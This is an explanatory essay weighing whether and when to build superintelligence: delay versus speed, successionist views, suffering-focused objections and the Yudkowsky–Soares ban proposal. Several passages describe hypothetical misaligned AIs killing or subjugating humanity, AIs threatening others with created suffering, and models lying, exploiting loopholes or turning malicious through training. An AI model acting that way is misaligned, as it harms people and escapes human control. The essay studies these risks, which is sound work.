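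Barnett objected that the next generation of humans will also have different values. Utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago, so a utilitarian who fears AI for this reason should also fear future generations. The critic agreed that changing human values were a concern, but expected to have far more in common with future people than with misaligned AIs. The model exaggerates the gap, since an AI that learns from human writing doesn't draw its values at random, but its conclusion holds as long as some gap exists.

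Another critic thought that most of the future's value would come from people who deliberately tried to create it, because a computer designed to support the best possible lives could produce far more welfare than one designed for ordinary work. Even a small altruistic minority could therefore create more value than everyone else's consumption. Barnett answered that happiness counts equally whether the motive behind it is selfish or altruistic. He also argued that few humans are utilitarians, and that apart from having children, people most often create other conscious beings for food.

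This critic guessed that a future under other humans would achieve between a fifth and a twentieth of the value he hoped for, and that one under misaligned AIs would achieve between a twentieth and a hundredth. Pairing the two high guesses gives a *b* of 0.25, and pairing the two low guesses gives 0.2. On these guesses, the break-even risk would be 25–33% higher than if AI successors were worthless, so Barnett's point is a modest correction.

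Another problem is that the AIs Barnett has in mind would not cause the catastrophe in step 2. When critics pressed him, he said that by "unaligned" he meant AIs that don't fully share our preferences, as employees don't fully share their employer's, and that he expected them to be docile and to fit into human culture. Such AIs might well deserve a share of the future, but *b* should reflect only AIs that were willing to kill or subjugate everyone. A galactic civilisation would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, so AIs that killed us anyway would probably care little about the welfare of others.

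### Suspending judgement

Barnett thinks that the evidence is too weak to say whether AIs or humans would create more welfare, and that utilitarians should therefore suspend judgement instead of treating delay as the default. He puts the chance that alignment work is harmful on utilitarian grounds above 30%, perhaps above 40%.

Suspending judgement is difficult for someone who maximises expected value. In Bostrom's calculation, removing a 1% risk of losing a billion-year future is worth a delay of 10 million years. If AI successors would achieve a fraction *b* of that future's value, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million × (1 − *b*) years, which is still a million years when *b* is 0.9. A ten-year delay would be too long only if AI successors were worth more than 99.9999% of a human future.

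Barnett's own probabilities don't make *b* that high. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AIs' future would be worth 1.5 and a 60% chance that it would be worth 0.5. The average is 0.9, which is the case that justifies a million years. Barnett would reject this calculation. He told one commenter that if a slight lean towards one side could decide such matters, we would keep changing our strategy because of fragile arguments. This worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the calculations behind the astronomical-waste argument, and a utilitarian who sets them all aside is no longer reasoning strictly by expected value.

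Fragile evidence is also a reason to learn more before doing something irreversible. Several commenters pointed out that if people stay in charge and discover that AIs would make better use of the universe, they can hand it over later. Suppose our future is worth 1, and the AIs' future is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5. If people could find out which, and handed over only in the good case, the future would be worth 1.25 on average. Even a one in a thousand chance of this happening would justify a delay of about 250,000 years, as long as nothing else destroyed humanity first.

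Barnett answered that this gives human values a special status, since people might never choose what a utilitarian would. He sees both alternatives as ways of being replaced. We can grow old and give way to the next generation, or build AI and perhaps give way to it, with a chance of living much longer ourselves. He is right that the value of an option depends on who holds it. But to dismiss that value completely, he would have to show that people would almost never use the option well, and his observation that most people aren't utilitarians doesn't show that.

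### Is it only species bias?

Barnett suspects that people who want to delay AI value humanity as an abstract category, much as a nationalist might care more about the survival of a nation than about the people in it. He describes two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone alive has two hellish years and dies in pain, and then a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the first.

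They probably would, but that shows only that people don't value the species above everything else. A fairer test would give everyone alive the same hundred years in both cases and change only who came after them. Many people would then choose humans, and they can give reasons that don't depend on biology.

One commenter compared humanity to a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot is harmed if it never exists, but the couple want the baby, and that is a reason to have it. Similarly, most people alive today want humanity to continue. Barnett replied that this wish must be fairly weak, since people spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations. But as the commenter pointed out, nobody expects their own savings to affect whether humanity survives, and people might behave very differently if they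 could vote on it.

Other reasons come from relationships and shared projects. People inherit institutions, unfinished scientific work and obligations from earlier generations, and hope later ones will continue them. A reader observed that many people who fear AI would be happy for digital copies of human minds to settle space, which suggests they don't care much about genes. Barnett thought this view merely stretched the idea of a species to include such copies. His response seems unfair, because someone who cares about a project can welcome anyone who continues it, including an AI, and can regret a human society that abandons it.

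Sauchelli goes further and asks whether some AIs could count as "us". If so, a future in which only those AIs survived might not always be our extinction. People who value cultural continuity therefore have no reason to prefer every possible human future to every possible AI future, but they do have reason to fear a takeover, which would end the relationships and most of the projects they care about.

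Barnett's charge is strongest against people who claim to be impartial. A strict utilitarian can't give extra weight to humanity's projects just because they are ours. But most people are not strict utilitarians, and wanting their own civilisation to continue is no more prejudiced than parents loving their own children. *V*, the value of humanity's survival in the calculation for people now alive, can include that wish.

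### What living people stand to gain

If Barnett is right about successors, the choice depends mainly on how it affects people now alive. He supposed that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 68 million people would die each year, so 680 million, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. The pause would save only 1% of people in expectation. The critic he was answering agreed that a pause is bad for living people if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger reduction.

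Like Bostrom's model, the example assumes that AI would prevent deaths as soon as it arrived. The result also depends on whose interests we consider. The critic, who was in his mid-twenties, thought he could safely wait 20 years. Barnett found that a typical American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, about the same as Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him within 20 years. He also asked whether the critic had older relatives, who would be more likely to die during the wait.

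Barnett suggests that living people should favour speed if the risk is below about 15%, and in his other essay he puts the limit at one in three. He bases the higher figure on Jones's model, but if AI doesn't lengthen lives, the model gives a limit that high only when gamma is about 1. Both limits also come from comparing building AI with not building it, whereas the case for delay depends on how quickly the risk would fall. If the risk is 15% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting another year lowers it by 1.5 percentage points, while about 0.8% of people die. In that case, even someone who cared only about people now alive should wait.

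### The view that AIs ought to replace people

Barnett asks us not to assume that AI successors would be worse than humans. Some people go much further and want AI to replace us. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* names Google co-founder Larry Page as a possible supporter of this view, because he reportedly argued in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity. He has compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further.

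Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Sutton compares AIs to children, whom we wouldn't want to be able to switch off. His view is closer to accepting replacement than to demanding it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise separates successionists such as Faggella, who oppose tormenting or destroying people, from more extreme groups. It mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI as a god.

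Jan Kulveit expects such ideas to spread whether or not they are true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and that people can relieve the tension by deciding that replacement would be heroic, desirable or inevitable. This might explain why someone finds the view attractive, but it doesn't refute it. Other people reject replacement outright. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes the former congressman Brad Carson, who wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

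In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller gives a careful argument for replacing humans with AIs. He assumes that we will be able to make conscious AIs that lack our illnesses, cruelty and impossible desires. He defends the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if different individuals will exist as a result. Most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own benefit, although doing so would also change who is born. Shiller sees no good way to accept a duty not to make the future worse while denying that we have a reason to make it better. Since AIs could use the planet's resources to live better lives than ours, he concludes that the decent thing would be to let them take our place.

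Shiller rules out force and suicide. In his proposal, people would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not claim that replacement is a strict duty, and he would not stop anyone from having children. He answers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth by saying that we could make AIs imperfect too. A hostile takeover would meet none of his conditions, so his argument does not support risking one.

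Even on Shiller's assumptions, it is unclear why humanity would have to disappear. He is thinking of a single planet with limited resources, but if AIs could settle the supercluster, they could leave the solar system to people and give up only about one star in ten trillion. That would preserve nearly all the benefit without requiring people to give up their future. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, consider a case where sharing is impossible because the Earth has become uninhabitable for all carbon-based life. They propose silicon successors that would inherit a human-like way of thinking. Their proposal is much easier to accept, because otherwise nobody would survive.

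## The suffering-focused argument against building it

The arguments so far mostly treat a successful superintelligence as better than none, and disagree about how much risk to take for it. Some people doubt that success would be an improvement. If they are right, building could have a lower expected value than forgoing even if extinction were very unlikely and AI did exactly what its makers wanted. They draw on three claims:

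- Suffering counts for more than happiness, so a great deal of happiness may fail to make up for a little suffering.
- Creating a miserable life is a harm, but failing to create a happy one is no loss. Philosophers call this the asymmetry.
- A civilisation with very advanced technology could contain suffering on an enormous scale.

The argument requires the factual claim about technology and at least one of the two claims about value. People can accept either value claim without the other.

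### How much suffering should count

Suppose success would produce 99 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, while never building it would produce neither. If a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, building is worth 99 − *w*. That is 98 if the two count equally and 89 if suffering counts ten times as much. Building is worse than not building if *w* is above 99.

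This threshold depends heavily on what share of all future experience is suffering. If the share were a tenth, the threshold would be 9, and if it were a thousandth, the threshold would be 999. A chance of extinction doesn't change the threshold in this example, because extinction and never building are both worth zero. A chance of a terrible future lowers it sharply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that building leads to 50 units of suffering and no happiness. The expected value is then 0.9(99 − *w*) − 0.1 × 50*w*, or 89.1 − 5.9*w*, and the threshold falls to about 15. If the chance is 20%, it falls to about 7.

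In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that suffering should count roughly 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, given uncertainty about which moral view is right. On those weights, a future with 1% suffering is still very good, so anyone who shares his estimate should worry mainly about the chance of a far worse future.

A weight of 10 or 100 is hard to interpret because happiness and suffering have no natural unit. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, suggests asking how many days of intense pleasure one would trade for a period of intense pain, and notes that the worst pains tend to seem larger than the best pleasures. But someone who already counts agony as many units of suffering because it is so intense would be double-counting if they also applied a large weight for that reason.

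Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of extreme suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes this as giving suffering lexical priority. On such a view there is no threshold to calculate, and we should choose whichever option leads to the smaller amount of extreme suffering. That would mean turning down a paradise for trillions of people to prevent one extra case of torture, which many people find impossible to accept.

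People with more ordinary views can also end up opposing a vast future. DiGiovanni notes that many of us think each extra happy life adds less value the more there are, but each extra miserable life is equally bad however many there are. Suppose the total value of happiness can never exceed 1, and a utopia around a single star is worth 0.5. Suppose also that suffering adds up without limit, and a star system full of it is worth −0.5. If 1% of a civilisation's resources produced suffering, each star would subtract 0.005. The civilisation would be very good around one star, but worse than nothing if it spread to more than 200.

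Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, show that on such views, eliminating suffering becomes almost all that matters. They doubt these views, partly because the limit must apply to what humanity adds, however much happiness exists elsewhere in the universe.

Averaging over different weights for suffering doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on how we put the different moral views on a common scale. Suppose someone is 90% confident that suffering counts the same as happiness and thinks there is a 10% chance that it counts 1,000 times as much. If we assume that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, building in the 99-to-1 example has an expected value of −1.9. If we assume instead that a unit of suffering is worth the same on both, the expected value is 88.1, because the pessimistic view then counts happiness at only a thousandth of its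 usual value. Moorhouse and MacAskill run into the same problem when they compare a cautious plan for the future with an ambitious one, because which plan is better depends on the scale they use.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

The asymmetry can count against building transformative AI even if suffering is given no more weight than happiness. DiGiovanni applies it to whole lives, so a life counts as miserable only if it contains more suffering than happiness.

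The philosopher David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. In support, he points out that we feel sad for people suffering in a distant country but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. On this view, a person who never exists avoids pain, which is an advantage, and misses out on pleasure, which is no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone whose happy life contains only a single pinprick of pain.

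The table applies these views to the 99 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, assuming they all belong to people who would not otherwise exist.

| View | Suffering spread thinly over happy lives | Suffering concentrated in miserable lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness and suffering count equally | 98 | 98 |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | −1 | −1 |
| DiGiovanni's version of the asymmetry | 0 | −1 |
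| Benatar | −1 | −1 |

Under a strict asymmetry, if one child in a thousand will have a miserable life, the happiness of the other 999 counts for nothing, and it would be better if the whole generation were never born. Most people reject this conclusion, but Benatar accepts it and thinks humanity should gradually die out by having no more children. Others take it as a reason to give happy lives at least some positive value, so that a future with enough of them can outweigh some misery.

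Both versions of the asymmetry allow that people now alive could gain from superintelligence. Benatar thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. So a superintelligence that gave existing people longer and better lives, without bringing anyone new into existence, could be good on his view. He would object to the enormous population that might follow.

### How a successful civilisation could create vast suffering

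The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warned that humanity could survive without reaching utopia, and that settling space might produce suffering on a cosmic scale, a kind of danger researchers call an s-risk. DiGiovanni compares this danger to the Industrial Revolution, which made people much richer but also led to factory farming. Farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. The animals' suffering was a side effect of producing cheap meat.

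If computers can be conscious, digital minds could suffer in a similar way. A civilisation spread across many stars might use huge numbers of them as workers. If minds that suffered were cheaper to design or worked better, their owners would have a reason to tolerate the suffering. Scientists might also simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals really felt hunger and disease, and removing those experiences would make the simulation less accurate. Much depends on how easy it is to design useful minds that don't suffer. If it is very easy, even a little concern for digital minds might be enough to prevent their suffering.

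Conflict between powerful AIs is another danger. Two AIs might both prefer a bargain to a fight but fail to agree because they have private information or different ideas of what is fair. One could then threaten to create the kind of suffering the other most wants to prevent. Anthis notes that threats often work without anyone carrying them out, but an AI might sometimes carry one out to make its later threats believable.

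People could also use obedient AI to be cruel. Sadism often occurs with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually likely to seek power. If one of them became a dictator, AI could keep the regime in place indefinitely. Even rulers who aren't sadists might inflict extreme punishments, because the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is very common.

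DiGiovanni therefore thinks that making AI do what people want is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing s-risks. It would stop an uncontrolled AI from creating suffering for its own purposes, but it would also give more power to whoever controlled the AI. Partial success might be worse than complete failure. An AI indifferent to people would not aim to make them suffer, but a small mistake in training one to care about suffering might lead it to try to cause suffering. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as many of them as possible.

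None of this establishes how likely an s-risk is. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and that nobody has direct evidence for them. Most people and AIs would prefer to use a galaxy's resources for something other than creating suffering.

### Whether the good would outweigh the bad

Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, scored the arguments for and against a good future and combined the scores in several ways. The expected value of humanity's expansion into space was highly negative in about 30% of the results, weakly negative in 40% and weakly positive in 30%. It was highly positive in almost none. Anthis urges readers to be very skeptical of the numbers, which reflect one person's judgement about very abstract arguments. Anthis counts a unit of suffering as equal to a unit of happiness, so someone can reach a pessimistic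 conclusion without giving suffering special weight.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more optimistic. They first consider a civilisation like ours that spreads through space and takes its animals along. For every human there are about 10,000 other vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders, and most small wild animals die painfully soon after birth. In their model, this future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person on the first measure and a thousandth on the second, so the result depends on how much very small animals matter.

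Brauner and Grosse-Holz then looked at what powerful people or AIs would want. Such agents might well care about things that seem worthless to us, but they are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want. Many people want others to be happy, and few want them to suffer. Some future beings might therefore create minds designed for happiness, and far fewer would create minds designed for misery.

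A civilisation could outweigh a lot of suffering by spending a small share of its resources on this deliberate happiness. Suppose it spends 1% on minds designed for happiness and 99% on workers whose lives are slightly unpleasant. If the happy minds produce 1,000 times as much happiness per unit of resources as the workers produce suffering, happiness exceeds suffering by about ten to one. That would satisfy most people, but not someone who thinks suffering counts 20 times as much as happiness.

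The example also leaves out the possibility that the workers' suffering is severe. Factory farming shows how much harm people can do without wanting to, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that side effects could be devastating if those in power were indifferent. They still conclude that the expansion of humanity's descendants into space would be bad only on strongly suffering-focused views. Derek Parfit also leaned towards thinking that the good in history would outweigh the bad. Mogensen calls his discussion brief and inconclusive in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

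Brauner and Grosse-Holz think little is gained from the possibility that wiser descendants would decide against settling space if they could see that it would go badly. When they let the value of the future range from about −0.9 to 0.9, the option to stop was worth only 0.07, because indifferent or malicious rulers would do most of the harm and would not choose to stop. Anthis adds that expansion might be impossible to reverse once self-replicating probes had left for other stars. This is a reason to improve institutions and values before building superintelligence.

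Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that if humanity died out, aliens, a later species on Earth or a misaligned AI might settle space instead, and might treat other beings worse than we would. This gives even pessimists a reason to prevent extinction, but not to build superintelligence, because humanity also survives if nobody builds it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that preventing extinction by misaligned AI is probably good even on the most suffering-focused view they consider, since such an AI would settle space.

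### Why survival alone may secure little

MacAskill agrees that surviving does not guarantee a good future, but he worries mainly about happiness that might never exist. He thinks humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century without a permanent loss of control, but expects the future that follows to be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. If we take 80% and 10% as exact, eliminating every risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2%, of the value of the best future. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

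Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest the figure is low because the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as how many beings there are, how people treat digital minds and whether anyone bans the most valuable experiences. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. Even a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48. People in such a future might be rich, free and content without noticing what was wrong, much as many people in earlier societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

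A future that falls far short of the best may still be very good. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren or neutral, because our own world without its pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. On this point, MacAskill and Moorhouse differ from people who think success would be worse than nothing. MacAskill says avoiding vast suffering might be the top priority on some values, but he suspects that working to make good futures better is generally more useful.

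MacAskill's figures give little support to forgoing superintelligence. If forgoing it left humanity on Earth forever, a total utilitarian would greatly prefer a galactic civilisation that achieved a tenth of its potential. But the figures do strengthen the case for delay. If waiting raised the expected value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best, that would be worth as much as eliminating a 20% risk of catastrophe. MacAskill lists slowing superintelligence development and giving AIs rights among the ways to improve the future. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that longtermists have similarly shifted their attention towards dangers from AI other than extinction.

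### What forgoing would achieve

The 99-to-1 example left out the suffering that would continue without transformative AI, which made forgoing it look better than it is. People would still fall ill and grieve, farmers would still raise billions of animals in terrible conditions, and wild animals would still starve. Moorhouse and MacAskill think animal farming alone may cause enough suffering to cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries.

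Suppose that forgoing leads to 2 units of happiness and half a unit of suffering. Building is then better as long as 99 − *w* > 2 − 0.5*w*, so the threshold for *w* rises from 99 to 194. If forgoing led to at least one unit of suffering, building would be better whatever weight we gave to suffering. So people who think suffering matters far more than anything else should ask whether superintelligence would increase or reduce total suffering.

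Superintelligence might well reduce suffering on Earth. It could help people treat pain, produce meat without animals and eventually look after wild animals. DiGiovanni thinks severe suffering may disappear by default if humanity avoids s-risks, especially if AI does what people want. Ordinary technology might achieve some of this too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the number of farmed animals per person to fall, even though meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. They also point out that humanity has permanently reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats. If most wild animals have bad lives, their continuing decline would make a world without superintelligence somewhat better than it looks.

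The possible harm is much larger in space. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end all suffering on Earth, but that building it might instead spread suffering to 10,000 stars, with as much around each star as Earth now contains. That is only a billionth of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster. Suppose also that the suffering in space would last as long as the suffering on Earth otherwise would. Then someone who cares only about reducing suffering should forgo superintelligence if the chance of the bad outcome is above about one in 10,000.

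The suffering-focused argument relies on a small probability of enormous harm, just as some arguments for settling space rely on a small probability of enormous benefit. Concern about suffering can also be a reason to build superintelligence. If many planets have animals that suffer as wild animals do here, an advanced civilisation might be able to help them, and forgoing superintelligence would make that less likely.

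Never building superintelligence would not rule out s-risks either. People might still settle space with weaker technology and take wildlife with them, or mistreat conscious AIs much less capable than superintelligence. And if a government needed sweeping powers to enforce a permanent ban, a cruel ruler could inherit those powers.

### Why many people work on safer AI instead

Many people who want to prevent s-risks try to influence how companies build AI instead of trying to stop them. DiGiovanni thinks people will probably develop AI as capable as humans this century, and that its successors may lock in their own goals for a very long time. Preventing the worst outcomes might require controlling only a few aspects of an AI's behaviour, such as how it responds to threats, which could be easier than solving the whole alignment problem.

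Another reason is cooperation with people who have other values. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group lobbying against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to compromise. Someone who wants a vast civilisation and someone who fears it can both support making AI less likely to create extreme suffering, even if they still disagree about how much suffering counts.

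The Center on Long-Term Risk works on ways for AIs to bargain without disastrous conflicts. It favours "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to bargaining that leave no side worse off. For example, developers could give an AI an extra goal of preventing something harmless, so that anyone threatening the AI would threaten to do the harmless thing instead of causing real suffering. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes plans to turn this research into specific proposals for AI companies.

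Its researchers also study how AIs become malicious. They helped discover that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general. One remedy they developed is to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour during training, which makes the model less likely to show it unprompted. They have also tested whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. Much of this work is useful only if AI companies adopt it, which may give the researchers a further reason to cooperate with those companies.

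Such work could still do more harm than good. Teaching AIs to care about more kinds of beings might prevent cruelty, but it might also encourage a civilisation to create more of those beings, some of whom would have miserable lives. Jesse Clifton wrote in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he was stepping down as director because he had come to think nobody can tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks lower or raise expected suffering. The group's other conceptual researchers, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view. The new leaders agreed the problem was serious but thought the work should continue.

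Clifton's doubt applies at least as much to a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a ban would affect whether and how humanity settles space, who holds power on Earth and how long animal farming lasts. He decided to spend part of his time on funding animal welfare, where he thinks the case for doing good is stronger, though he isn't confident it escapes the same doubt.

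## Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban and the world it would leave

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI would kill everyone on Earth. Their case for a ban doesn't depend on unusual views about suffering or population.

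If that is true, it hardly matters how wonderful success would be. At a risk of 99%, a success worth 100 adds only 1 to the expected value of building. On Bostrom's figures, people now alive could expect to live 14 more years if someone launched at that risk, and 40 more if nobody ever did. Building is then the worse choice on almost any view that values human survival, though it could still be the better choice for someone who thinks AI successors would do as well as we would.

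The risk has to be extremely high to have this effect. At a 95% risk, launching now would give a life expectancy of 70 years, so someone who only wanted to live as long as possible should still prefer it to never launching. But they would do far better to wait if safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year. The best launch date in Bostrom's model would then be about 15 years away, and life expectancy would rise to almost 790 years.

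Disputes about extinction generally seem to arise from different predictions about what AI will do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and they may have reasons they don't mention.

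### Why they expect everyone to die

IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) gives the book's main premises. AI will keep improving past the human level. The goals that developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. Because developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, engineers can't inspect what a system is planning. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the expected result as a loss of control by default, even if no one intends harm.

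*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, explains the technical worry in more detail. An automated training process sets billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers already fail to stop their models from lying or exploiting loopholes. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Such a system might kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

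These are good reasons to think that a catastrophe could happen, but the book needs to show that it almost certainly would. In the review *More Was Possible*, Collier complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain.

### Their answer about the benefits

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". Yudkowsky himself once wanted to build AI as quickly as possible. He now thinks the best option is to take as long as the work requires, an option that people leave out when they present the choice as "now or never".

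He also answers the argument that delay leads to more deaths. If superintelligence would kill everyone, building it early would not save people dying of old age. Researchers can keep developing gene therapy and cancer vaccines without it, and specialised AI can speed up their work. People who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved in the hope that later doctors will revive them.

We can add brain preservation to Bostrom's figures. If it gives each person a 5% chance of another 1,400 years, forgoing superintelligence gives each person an expected 40 + 70 = 110 years, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 92%. A launch at a risk of 95% would no longer be worthwhile even as a last resort. But 5% may be too high. The brain would have to be preserved well and stored safely for decades, and someone would have to learn how to revive the person. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI capable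 of offering immortality could almost surely revive people. So preservation helps most if people eventually build such an AI, and it reduces the loss from a delay much more than the loss from a permanent ban.

### What a ban would prohibit and permit

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a worldwide halt might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades. The main limits concern training compute, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

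| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is low by recent standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and companies could develop AI for specific purposes such as self-driving cars.

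Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules, and might use stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. According to IBTimes, Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that air strikes should destroy data centres that violated such limits. Enforcing the ban could therefore start a war, and that risk counts against the ban even if enforcement would also deter violations.

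The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power required falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without approval. Limits on chips alone would not last for decades. The research ban would be easier to enforce than it sounds, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But it would prohibit some work that would otherwise count as ordinary science.

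Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up beneficial AI abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI, and risk exposing secrets during inspections. Governments could also abuse the monitoring. They argue that the risk of abuse is worse if the race continues, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Another danger is that a temporary halt would become permanent.

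Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, protection against misuse, and a single internationally monitored project. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a similar condition in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced to ban superintelligence. The ban would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules.

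The draft may already need stricter rules. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before developers trained AI that could cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, because after that point governments would also have to control how people used existing models. They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but AI agents have become much more capable since then.

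Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that governments should act even if the risk is only 10%, because nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of extinction from nuclear power. But at that level of risk, a halt of decades makes sense mainly for people who also care about later generations. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, and 0.8% of people die each year, a wait of about four years is best for people now alive. If the risk starts at 95%, the best wait for them is about 26 years.

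### What surveys and forecasts say about the risk

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the largest such survey to be published. They asked for the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Two other versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

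*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts and by superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions). They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 10% if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and at 2% if progress was slow and AI was only a capable assistant.

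| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% or 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
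| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

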